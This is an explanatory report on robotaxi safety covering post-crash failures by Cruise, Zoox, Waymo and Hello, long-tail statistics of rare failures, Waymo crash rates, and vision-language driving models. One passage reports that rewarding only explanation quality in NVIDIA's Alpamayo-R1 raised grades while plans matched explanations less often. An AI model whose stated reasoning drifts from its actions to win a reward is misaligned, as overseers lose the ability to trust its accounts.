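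Crashes between other road users can also involve robotaxis in different ways. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into the front of a stationary Waymo car, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. On July 26, a driver in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo car with two riders in it, The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports. Neither published account describes anyone under the Waymo car, but the two crashes show that a large fleet will repeatedly be close to people whom other drivers have just injured.

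Vogt's description therefore fits the sequence of events, but it was a poor reason to keep the fleet running. Cruise made that decision the day after the crash, about three weeks before it finished the analysis that estimated one such dangerous collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. These collisions would still be rare at that rate, but Cruise had driven far too few miles to judge a rate that low.

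The crash combines two kinds of rarity. The first was an unusual configuration before contact, since the software handled the woman and the Nissan properly as long as they moved separately. The second was a failure of post-crash behaviour. Dragging the woman would have been a failure even if the first collision had been unavoidable. The drag also depended on a design assumption that the last track before contact reliably shows where the car has hit something.

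### The recall of 950 vehicles

Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging when they briefed regulators the next day, and they showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began. On October 24, California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on October 26 and filed a recall a week later. The recall covered 950 vehicles and two years of software releases, back to October 26, 2021. The company had spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault might recur.

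Cruise's remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem. In its filing with NHTSA, Cruise said the updated robotaxi would have stayed where it was on October 2, but did not explain how. Cruise may have improved the estimate of the place of impact, or made staying still the normal response when the estimate was doubtful. The second change would protect people in many more positions. Cruise did not mention the map error or a wait for remote assistance in the filing.

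Success on one well-studied event is weak evidence about others, as with Uber's replay of the Tempe crash. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and planned to add it to the driverless ones before they returned to service. The company later left the robotaxi business, as NBC 6 notes, so there is no public record of how the update would have worked without a human in the car.

### A fallen scooter rider in San Francisco

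Another company's robotaxi had a related fault 19 months after the Cruise crash. On May 8, 2025, an electric scooter rider in San Francisco ran into an empty, stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car standing still or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, about 1 mph, could stop detecting a person lying at certain places next to it. The car might then move off. It did not have to misdiagnose the impact for this to happen, because moving off was normal once the software no longer detected the person.

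Zoox says the risk did not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. The filing does not specify whether that system detected the collision with the scooter. If it did, the alert did not keep the car from moving. Engadget's *Zoox issues another software recall for its robotaxis after a San Francisco collision* reports that the robotaxi stopped only after completing its turn.

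Zoox paused its driverless cars and updated all 270 recalled vehicles by May 21. According to Engadget, the update improves tracking and prevents a car from moving forward again when someone nearby is in a vulnerable position. Better tracking alone would have left the car dependent on detecting people where its sensors work worst. The restriction helps more if the software keeps a record of a person it can no longer detect, but Zoox has not said whether it does.

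### The child in Santa Monica

The best-documented recent contrast is a collision on January 23, 2026, when an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped vehicles near her school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). Waymo estimates from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

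NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. The girl fell, then walked to the curb. The car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. The girl had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

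This is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash, which was to stop, involve a person, and only then move. But this crash was much easier to handle. It happened in daylight, the girl was upright when the car hit her near the right headlight, and she soon walked away. The low speed probably helped too. A car at 6 mph has about a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 18.6 mph, so it is more likely to push a person over than to run over them. Hard braking before contact can therefore reduce the need for the most difficult software decisions afterwards.

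The collision does not show what Waymo's software would have done if the girl had been lying out of sight under the bumper. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, mainly to find out whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says the agency will also examine how the car responded after the impact.

### A trapped pedestrian in Zhuzhou

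On December 6, 2025, a robotaxi run by Hello, a company best known for shared bicycles, hit two people near a pedestrian crossing in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou, trapping one of them underneath. *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* (Zhou and Lin) describes footage of the car standing at the crosswalk while bystanders and police lift it to free the person. Both victims went to hospital.

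Keeping the car still prevents further dragging, but a person trapped under it is still in danger. The operator has to call rescuers, tell them how to disable the car, and keep it from moving while they work. In Zhuzhou, people on the street were the first to help, as the bystander in San Francisco had been by calling 911.

The authorities suspended Hello's local service, and police commissioned technical tests of the car, according to the AI Incident Database. Those tests may show whether the car stopped as soon as it hit the two people or kept moving with one of them underneath, which is unclear from the published accounts.

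## How quickly does more driving data reduce rare failures?

Cruise had driven more than five million miles before one of its cars injured a pedestrian. Ten times as much driving would have exposed its cars to additional rare events, but perhaps to only a small fraction of those that exist. A simple model shows what determines how quickly more driving data reduces rare failures.

### The unseen share

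Suppose that each mile of driving brings one situation, which is of type *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Suppose also that the developer cures each type for good as soon as a car has met it once. The probability that a type has not come up in *n* miles is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, or about exp(−*np*ᵢ) for a rare type. The expected share of miles that still bring a new type, called the unseen share, is therefore

*U*(*n*) ≈ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ exp(−*np*ᵢ).

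In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed this formula for a program that memorises the right answer for each type and fails only on types missing from its data. The program is a toy model of machine learning in general, but driving has the same basic problem that rare types may be missing from the data.

Two examples from Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) fit the formula. In both, a car encounters an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles. With 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the cars encounter every type about ten times. The unseen share of surprises falls to exp(−10), so the next new one comes after about 22 billion miles on average. With 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the cars encounter only 1 percent of them, and the average distance between surprises rises from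 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

Real situations do not all have the same frequency. The frequencies of words, for example, roughly follow a power law, in which the type at rank *i* has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−*a*), with *a* above 1. The closer *a* is to 1, the heavier the tail, meaning that rare types together make up more of the total. The unseen share then follows in a few steps:

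- After *n* miles, the fleet has probably met the types with a frequency above 1/*n* and missed most of the rarer ones.
- The frequency drops to 1/*n* at a rank of about *n*^(1/*a*).
- All types beyond rank *r* together have a frequency proportional to *r*^(−(*a* − 1)).
- Putting *n*^(1/*a*) in place of *r* gives an unseen share proportional to *n*^(−(1 − 1/*a*)).

Ten times the data cuts the unseen share about 3.2-fold if *a* is 2 (an exponent of −½), but only about 1.5-fold if *a* is 1.2 (an exponent of −⅙). A hundredfold cut takes 10,000 times the data if *a* is 2 and a trillion times if *a* is 1.2, where the tail is heavier.

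The unseen share shrinks much faster without a heavy tail. Hutter shows that it shrinks as exp(−*n*/*m*) when there are only *m* types, all equally common, and as 1/*n* when frequencies fall exponentially with rank. A forecast of how quickly driving data will remove surprises therefore depends mostly on a guess about the tail.

The amount of data needed also depends on the required reliability. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew (2026) that carmakers had hoped 99.9 percent would be enough but found that the bar was closer to 99.997 percent. If these figures referred to the share of situations a car has learned to handle, the share it has not learned would have to shrink 33-fold. That would take about 1,100 times the data if *a* is 2, and more than a billion times if *a* is 1.2.

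### How to estimate what a fleet has not met

A company can estimate the unseen share without knowing *a* by using the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual situations and 300 types appear only once, the next unusual situation has about a 3 percent chance of being a new type.

The estimate works because a type with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* observations with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types and dividing by *n* gives Σ*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which nearly equals the unseen share.

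*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can reliably estimate the unseen share accurately relative to its size without some assumption about the tail. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) shows that for power-law tails, the Good–Turing estimate converges on the right answer about as fast as any method can. The estimate may fail when frequencies fall exponentially, but unseen failures would then be a much smaller concern for a fleet.

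In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as a type of driving situation. A company will find many more types that occurred once if it separates floods by depth, lighting and speed limit than if it files them all together. The log also leaves out situations that the car failed to notice. Waymo's public safety data list crashes rather than unusual situations, so outsiders cannot make the estimate for its fleet.

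A related calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that has not yet been observed. If the true rate is *r* per mile, the chance of no events in *n* miles is exp(−*rn*). This equals 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. An event that never occurred in those miles could still have a rate of up to one per 90 million miles. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace an event that frequent would occur about every five months, or about twice a year.

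The rule also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo has replaced its software many times over those miles. In eight weeks, the fleet drives about 32 million miles on a release, so the rule can only limit the rate of a fault in that release to at most one event per 11 million miles.

Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They considered this impossible for test fleets before release. Waymo has since driven such distances, but mostly while carrying passengers.

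### Where the simple model breaks down

The model assumes that one encounter with a type of failure is enough to fix it, that the right response can be learned from the record of that encounter, that the world does not change, and that software updates break nothing. Each kind of rarity violates at least one of these assumptions.

| Kind of rarity | Assumption it mainly violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
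| Novel object | One encounter cures the type | A recording of a flood does not include the water's depth |
| Unusual configuration | One encounter cures the type | A repair for articulated buses may not help with a pickup towed backwards |
| Rule ambiguity | The record contains the right response; the world is stable | Human drivers pass stopped school buses; crews rearrange freeway closures |
| Post-crash behaviour | The record contains the right response | A recording of the Cruise crash does not include the result of staying still |

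Updates can break any of these behaviours. New releases caused both the Cruise bus collision and Waymo's school bus failures. Every release can reintroduce a type of failure that the developer had already fixed, and the model has no term for that.

A design assumption can also keep a failure from being fixed, even after a fleet encounters the situation that causes it. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the software still did not assign a goal to jaywalkers.

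Even in a stable world with perfect labels, a network may need to see a rare type of example many times to learn it. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, argue this mathematically in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026). They treat each training example as a small push on the network's settings. A rare type with probability *p* pushes in the right direction each time it appears, so after *T* training examples its total push is proportional to *pT*.

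Ordinary driving also pushes the network around at random, because a scene often has several acceptable responses and the recording contains only one. These pushes mostly cancel, but their sum still grows in proportion to √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of values that describe each input. The rare lesson stands out only if *pT* is larger than that, which requires

*T* > 1 / (*dp*²).

A failure type that is ten times as rare takes a hundred times as much data here, compared with ten times as much in the simple model. For a power-law tail, this difference halves the exponent from 1 − 1/*a* to (1 − 1/*a*)/2. The table gives the factor by which more data cuts the remaining failures.

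| | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the data, one encounter cures | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 times the data, noisy learning | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times the data, one encounter cures | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times the data, noisy learning | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive the slower rate for a small artificial network in which 90 percent of the examples are of one ambiguous type. They conjecture that large networks do worse. A developer can avoid much of the problem by showing the network rare examples more often than they occur on the road. Mobileye sells an alternative to learning everything from raw driving data, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The basic point still seems right, since few developers would expect a network to learn how to handle an unusual tow from one recording.

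### Waymo's scaling study

The best public measurement of how more data affects a driving model comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks on up to 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, with human safety drivers at the wheel throughout. Each network received five seconds of history, including the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and predicted how eight of them would move over the next eleven seconds. The networks had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

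The prediction error fell smoothly as the researchers increased computing power, network size and data together. It followed a power law plus a constant, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^(*b*) + *L*∞, where *C* is the amount of computing, *a* is a coefficient unrelated to the tail, *b* is negative, and *L*∞ is the error that more computing does not remove. This constant may reflect real unpredictability in traffic, but the researchers thought it more likely to come from the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples and the basic scene descriptions given to the networks.

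The study's best-known exponents describe how to divide computing power between network size and training examples, not how quickly rare failures disappear. As computing power *C* increased, the best network size grew as *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples as *C*^0.44. With ten times the computing power, a developer should use a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so driving needs more data relative to the size of the model. One possible reason is that most recordings contain uneventful driving, such as going straight, so a network needs many of them to learn less common manoeuvres.

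The researchers also tested whether better predictions led to better driving. They briefly retrained the networks to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations, in which some of the other road users reacted to the car. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As computing power increased, the number of failures fell along a similar curve, again towards a constant. This result is important because earlier studies had often found that good predictions did not carry over to driving. The researchers caution that their range of computing power was too narrow to establish a power law for the failures.

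The study is less informative about rare events. The researchers chose test scenes for interest and diversity, but published no separate results for unusual types. A type that occurs once per 10 million miles had only a 43 percent chance of appearing at least once in the training data. The failure test also used human driving as its standard. A car that drove past a stopped school bus, as the recorded driver had, would have passed the test if it hit nothing.

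Networks that learned only from the movements of other road users could predict the test car's own path reasonably well, and ten miles of observed driving helped as much as two to three miles driven by a safety driver. A company can therefore learn from every car its sensors detect. The researchers also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who trained a model on 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 kinds of scenario. The model's performance improved with more data, following a power law. Increasing the share of long-tail scenes improved it significantly further, which supports choosing data carefully as well as collecting more.

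### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo (2026) published its latest safety figures on September 24. They compare its 271.3 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

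The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault and records the worst injury to anyone involved. Waymo's numbers come from its reports to NHTSA, and the human numbers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city.

The benchmark for injury crashes includes a correction for the roughly 32 percent of such crashes that people do not report to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent, so the correction cannot account for most of the difference. The rates for serious injuries and air bag deployments include no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

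Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. It also mixes old and new software. In several cities, the figures for serious injuries are still based on very few miles. Waymo had no such crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and the rule of three shows how much that means:

- In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles give an upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15.
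- In Austin, 21.1 million miles give a bound of 0.14, slightly below the human rate of 0.17.
- In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a bound of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the clean record does not yet prove an advantage.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has changed little with more miles. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes of any kind. A hundred million miles later, the figures were 95 and 82 percent. The change for serious injuries is weak evidence of improvement because the latest data imply only about three such crashes.

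The numbers show no sign that injury crashes keep falling steadily with mileage, but the extra driving may still have improved the cars. Cumulative figures respond slowly to recent improvements, and Waymo cannot prevent every crash that other drivers cause. Of the roughly 180 remaining injury crashes, 88 are front-to-rear collisions, and in many of them another driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo car.

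Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion but found a smaller effect. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This rate for Waymo is nearly twice the injury-crash rate that Waymo itself reports, so the institute probably counted a wider range of crashes. The result seems to have been weaker in Austin, judging by Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), though Waymo's own comparison shows no such weakness there.

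Critics question how much such comparisons can show. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. That is a good reason not to apply the rates to other roads, but human drivers in the benchmark use much the same streets. Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

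On the city streets where it operates, Waymo very probably has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. The overall difference is too large for these objections to account for.

### How low crash rates and repeated failures coexist

Waymo's cars can have this record and still repeatedly break the same traffic rule, because a crash rate counts only crashes and averages them over all miles. The school bus fault led to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the fault would add one injury crash per 1.2 billion miles, or about 0.0008 per million miles, to a rate of 0.67. That increase would be too small to notice in the statistics, although the fault would injure a child about every six years at the current pace.

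The closed-lane failures that recurred after Waymo's June repair affect the figures even less. They caused no collisions, and they happened on freeways, which the comparison excludes.

Averages can also mislead a developer during training. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcycle rider lying in the road. If this occurs with a small probability *p* and the system fails every time, the failure adds only about *p* to the average error that training tries to reduce, so training will do little to correct it. The car may then average a long distance between failures and still endanger anyone who falls in front of it in that way.

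A low crash rate is still good evidence about common dangers. Waymo argues that its rates are so low because its cars can handle dangers they meet regularly, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. Its record at intersections supports this, with 15 injury crashes compared with the 404 that the human benchmark predicts. Low crash rates provide little evidence about situations that come up once in 100 million miles, or about rule violations that usually hurt nobody.

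### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman has argued since 2018 that a heavy tail limits what road testing can achieve. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that developers might never reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures one at a time, because once they had dealt with the common surprises, most of the remaining ones would be new each time. Liu and Feng described a similar problem in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* (2022), in which a seemingly endless supply of improbable but dangerous scenarios remained after millions of test miles.

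In a more recent article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a sign on a pole, but the car should drive on in the first case and wait in the second. He also argues that retraining may not fix a known problem, citing the school bus violations that continued after Waymo's recordings in Austin. He suspects the cause is that companies increasingly train one large network to do everything, which makes faulty behavior hard to remove, but he calls this speculation. Waymo's account of a wrong ranking is a different explanation.

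Koopman calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, and concludes that any mistake by a car without faulty equipment must come from too little training on the situation. This explanation leaves out mistakes caused by design assumptions, such as Uber's, but his broader conclusion does not depend on how he defines edge cases. If surprises are as numerous as in his example with 100,000 types, the cars will keep meeting new ones for as long as they drive.

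He therefore expects companies to depend on remote assistance for a long time, and thinks catching enough edge cases to do without it is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. But remote staff can help only if the car detects that it needs help, and neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The staff also need a clear view of the scene, enough time and the means to act, and they can still make mistakes.

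### Can developers beat the simple model?

A larger fleet only partly solves the problem. After Waymo's planned fivefold expansion, its cars would drive a billion miles in about a year if mileage per car stayed the same. That would be enough to encounter every type of surprise in Koopman's example with 100 types. In his example with 100,000 types, the fleet would encounter only 1 percent of them a year.

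Generalisation could change the result much more. Suppose that the 100,000 types form 1,000 families of 100 similar types, and that a system learns to handle a whole family after meeting one member. Each family then appears once per billion miles. After a billion miles, the distance between surprises is 2.7 million miles, compared with 1.01 million without generalisation. After five billion, it is almost 150 million. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) predicts an S-shaped learning curve for data built from shared hidden rules. The error stays high until the network has enough examples to infer the rules, and then drops quickly. Experiments with deep image networks confirmed that shape.

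Driving data probably contain both general rules and isolated facts. The laws of motion apply to every vehicle, so a network that has learned them can predict how vehicles will move in many arrangements it has never seen. A hand signal or a local traffic rule is more like an isolated fact that the network has to learn separately.

Developers can also go looking for failures instead of waiting for them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe an in-house Mobileye tool called Meteor, which uses a model that handles both images and language to study a driving network's mistakes. It works in several steps:

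- It proposes a cause. In one example, a network overlooked people whose legs or heads were hidden.
- It searches an index of millions of hours of driving for similar scenes, such as people in draped clothing or people partly behind a car hood.
- It checks whether the network fails on those scenes much more often than average. If not, it drops the idea.
- It adds the scenes to the training data, and generates artificial ones if there are too few real ones.

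The goal is to choose the network's settings *θ* to achieve

min over *θ* of max over *s* of E[*ℓ*(*θ*, *s*)],

where *s* is a kind of scenario that the tool can describe in words and E[*ℓ*] is the average error over many variations of it. Training thus concentrates on the worst kind of scenario, however rare it is. The fallen motorcycle rider would get as much attention as a busy junction if the network handled both equally badly.

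Simulation can greatly reduce the driving needed to collect examples of a rare event. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter an event that occurs once per 100 million miles about every 25 weeks, so recording it 1,000 times would take roughly 480 years. A developer with one good recording could generate 1,000 simulated variations in a few days. Simulation can also speed up testing. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than by sampling ordinary traffic, by making dangerous traffic more common in a highway simulation and correcting the result for the change.

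Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no failure rates from before and after Meteor's retraining, so its benefit on the road is unknown. Their claim that the long tail can be listed "once you have the right semantic tools" is the main point in dispute. The tool starts from the network's mistakes on existing data, and a person or some other source has to supply the correct response. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what its makers have thought of. He now expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but not to solve the whole problem.

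The reply is convincing for failures that a developer has already found and can describe, such as a fallen rider or an oddly towed vehicle. Waiting for the fleet to meet more examples of these would waste time. The reply is less convincing for surprises that resemble nothing in the data, and nobody has published a measurement of how many of those remain.

Robotaxi companies could settle part of the dispute with their own logs. In a power-law tail, the number of different types of unusual situations a fleet has met grows as *n*^(1/*a*). If a company's list of these types becomes about three times as long while its mileage grows tenfold, *a* is near 2, and driving removes surprises fairly quickly. If the list becomes nearly seven times as long, *a* is near 1.2, and Koopman's ceiling is roughly correct.

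## Can models trained on more than driving handle what driving data lacks?

The estimates of how quickly surprises disappear assume that a system learns about roads only from driving. People also learn from other sources, so someone who has never encountered a flood knows from the news that moving water can carry a car away. Developers hope to give cars similar knowledge with vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text before they are adapted to driving. Such a model may correctly interpret a flood, a stop arm or a trapped person even if its driving data contains few examples.

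General models can describe unusual scenes well. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher reported that Gemini had correctly identified the whole of a rare, safety-critical scene, including a distant gas station. Vanhoucke's slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* show a model working out whether a car may park in a spot on a Wednesday at 4 p.m. However, this knowledge is useful in a car only if it can quickly change the car's path.

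### How general knowledge reaches the planner

The simplest design has no separate planner. EMMA, a Waymo research model based on Gemini, outputs the car's future positions from camera images, the car's past positions and a route command such as "turn left".

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) adds a written explanation and a second network. The vision-language model first writes a short reasoning trace, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A trajectory decoder then starts from random noise *x*₀ and turns it into a path in *K* steps:

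*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + *v*(*x*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *C*) / *K*.

Here *v* is a learned correction, *t*ₖ is how far the process has advanced, and *C* is the context, which contains the images, the car's recent motion and the reasoning trace. The trace can therefore influence every step, but the formula does not guarantee that the path will follow it.

Waymo's cars use a vision-language model to provide what Waymo (2026) calls semantic "hints". Waymo considers such models too slow and too weak at spatial judgement to control a car alone. Its example of where they help is a vehicle on fire ahead, when a car needs to understand more than which parts of the road are free.

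Writing an explanation takes time. On the hardware NVIDIA tested, *Alpamayo-R1* needed 99 milliseconds per plan, compared with 29 for a version without reasoning. Generating 40 tokens of text, or roughly 30 words, took about 70 milliseconds. At 40 mph, a car travels 1.8 metres in 99 milliseconds. If the language model also had to write out the path token by token, the total would rise to 312 milliseconds, in which the car would travel 5.6 metres. A separate decoder for the path largely solves this problem, as long as the explanation stays short.

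### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

The main public test of these models on real rare scenes is the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 segments of driving, which Waymo selected in two stages. Automatic rules and a language model first searched the recordings for 11 categories of scene, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins and debris. In a case study of 6.4 million miles, this search left 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. People then kept about 30 percent of those miles, or 0.03 percent of the original driving.

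The criteria include flooded roads, animals and uniformed people directing traffic. The rules relied on labels that Waymo's existing software attached to the recordings, so they could easily miss a hazard the software overlooked. A "Spotlight" category of hand-picked scenes, found with Gemini's help, partly makes up for this.

For each scene, human raters choose the earliest moment at which the critical event is visible. They then pick and rate three different paths from a set generated by another model. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a safety, legal or reaction-time fault and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and raters can deduct more if several faults combine. At least one of the three paths has to be acceptable, meaning rated 6 or more.

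The test compares a model's path with these three after three and five seconds. If a rated path has *s* points, the model's path earns

*s* × 0.1^max(*m* − 1, 0), where *m* = max(Δ_long / *τ*_long, Δ_lat / *τ*_lat).

The two Δ values measure how far apart the paths are along and across the direction of travel, and the *τ* values are the tolerances. At about 25 mph and above, the tolerances after three seconds are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it. A path 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point path earns 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3 points. The model's score is the best of its three results, averaged over the two times, and is never less than 4.

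This scoring accepts different reasonable responses, which is an advantage over measuring the distance to what the recorded driver did. But it measures emergency braking poorly. At 25 mph, a plan that stops 3 metres beyond the end of a perfect plan still gets 10 points, even if a pedestrian is standing in those 3 metres. The minimum score of 4 also makes serious failures hard to see in an average. A model that scored 9 in 80 percent of scenes and failed completely in the rest, scoring 4, would average 8.

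An average of 8 is close to the best published results. The table gives hidden test set scores that Seo and Joa (2026) collected in October 2026 for *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. Their own method ranks first.

| Method | Score | Uses a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | 8.135 | Yes |
| DriveMA | 8.079 | Yes |
| RAP | 8.043 | No |
| Poutine, winner of the 2025 challenge | 7.986 | Yes |

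*Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) describes RAP as not starting from a language model, yet RAP trails the leader by less than 0.1 points. A high score on this test apparently does not require general knowledge.

General training alone is not sufficient. *SWIFT* (2026) reports that two general vision-language models from the Qwen2.5 family scored 5.40 and 5.59 on Waymo's public validation scenes without any driving training. Poutine, which builds on the same family, scored 7.74 after training on a collection of driving recordings that included none from Waymo. Most of the ability to choose a path therefore came from driving data, even for scenes selected because they are rare.

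Results for the Spotlight scenes are more favourable to language models. *DriveMA* (2026) reports that the smaller version of its model scores 8.06 overall and 7.25 on Spotlight, compared with 7.72 and 6.41 for DiffusionLTF, which has no language model. The gap is more than twice as large on the Spotlight scenes, which contain many unusual objects, where general knowledge should help most. But FROST-Drive, which the same comparison lists among ordinary end-to-end planners, scores 7.09 on Spotlight, and the models also differ in training data and design.

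### Does reasoning improve the path?

NVIDIA tested *Alpamayo-R1* against a version that was trained on the same scenes but produced no reasoning. Each model proposed six paths, and the error was the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. This measure is lenient because a car can follow only one path. On difficult scenes, reasoning reduced the error over six seconds by about 12 percent, from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. On ordinary scenes with the same route information, the reduction was about 5 percent. Both versions had learned from general images and text, so the comparison measures the value of producing reasoning, not the value of that general training.

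In a more realistic test, the models controlled a simulated car in 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 11 percent of scenarios, down from 17 percent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, a difference of about one scenario. The distance driven between events that were the car's fault hardly changed. NVIDIA also used the model to drive a test car through city streets without human intervention, which shows that it can run in real time but provides little evidence about rare failures.

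The explanations can be wrong. In one construction scene, an early version of *Alpamayo-R1* described smooth traffic on a wet road and ignored the barriers. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. When training rewarded only the quality of the explanations, their average grade from another AI model rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of plans that matched the explanation fell from 62 to 53 percent. A separate reward for matching the plan to the explanation raised that share to 85 percent.

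Seo and Joa instead adjust how strongly the explanation affects the path. At each step, they calculate one correction with the reasoning trace and one without it, and combine them:

*v* = *v*_without + *w* (*v*_with − *v*_without).

A weight *w* of 0 removes the reasoning trace, and a weight of 1 leaves the model unchanged. A small controller chooses the weight at every step. The unchanged model finished 252 of 300 simulated scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision. It finished 243 without the reasoning and 262 with the controller. Reasoning therefore seems to help on balance, but less than it could. Each scene was run only once, so chance could explain part of these differences.

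### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

A car can also describe a danger correctly and drive into it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed stationary obstacles in front of a simulated car controlled by Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model. In 58 percent of samples, the planned path ran into the obstacle. The model had detected it, because a simple classifier could tell almost without error whether an obstacle was there from the model's internal representation of the images.

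The failure persisted when the model could replan as it approached. The model had driven 18 reconstructed street scenes without a front collision, but when the researchers put a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead, it collided in 13 of them. Gentle braking of at most 1.4 m/s² at the relevant moments would have been enough to avoid a collision.

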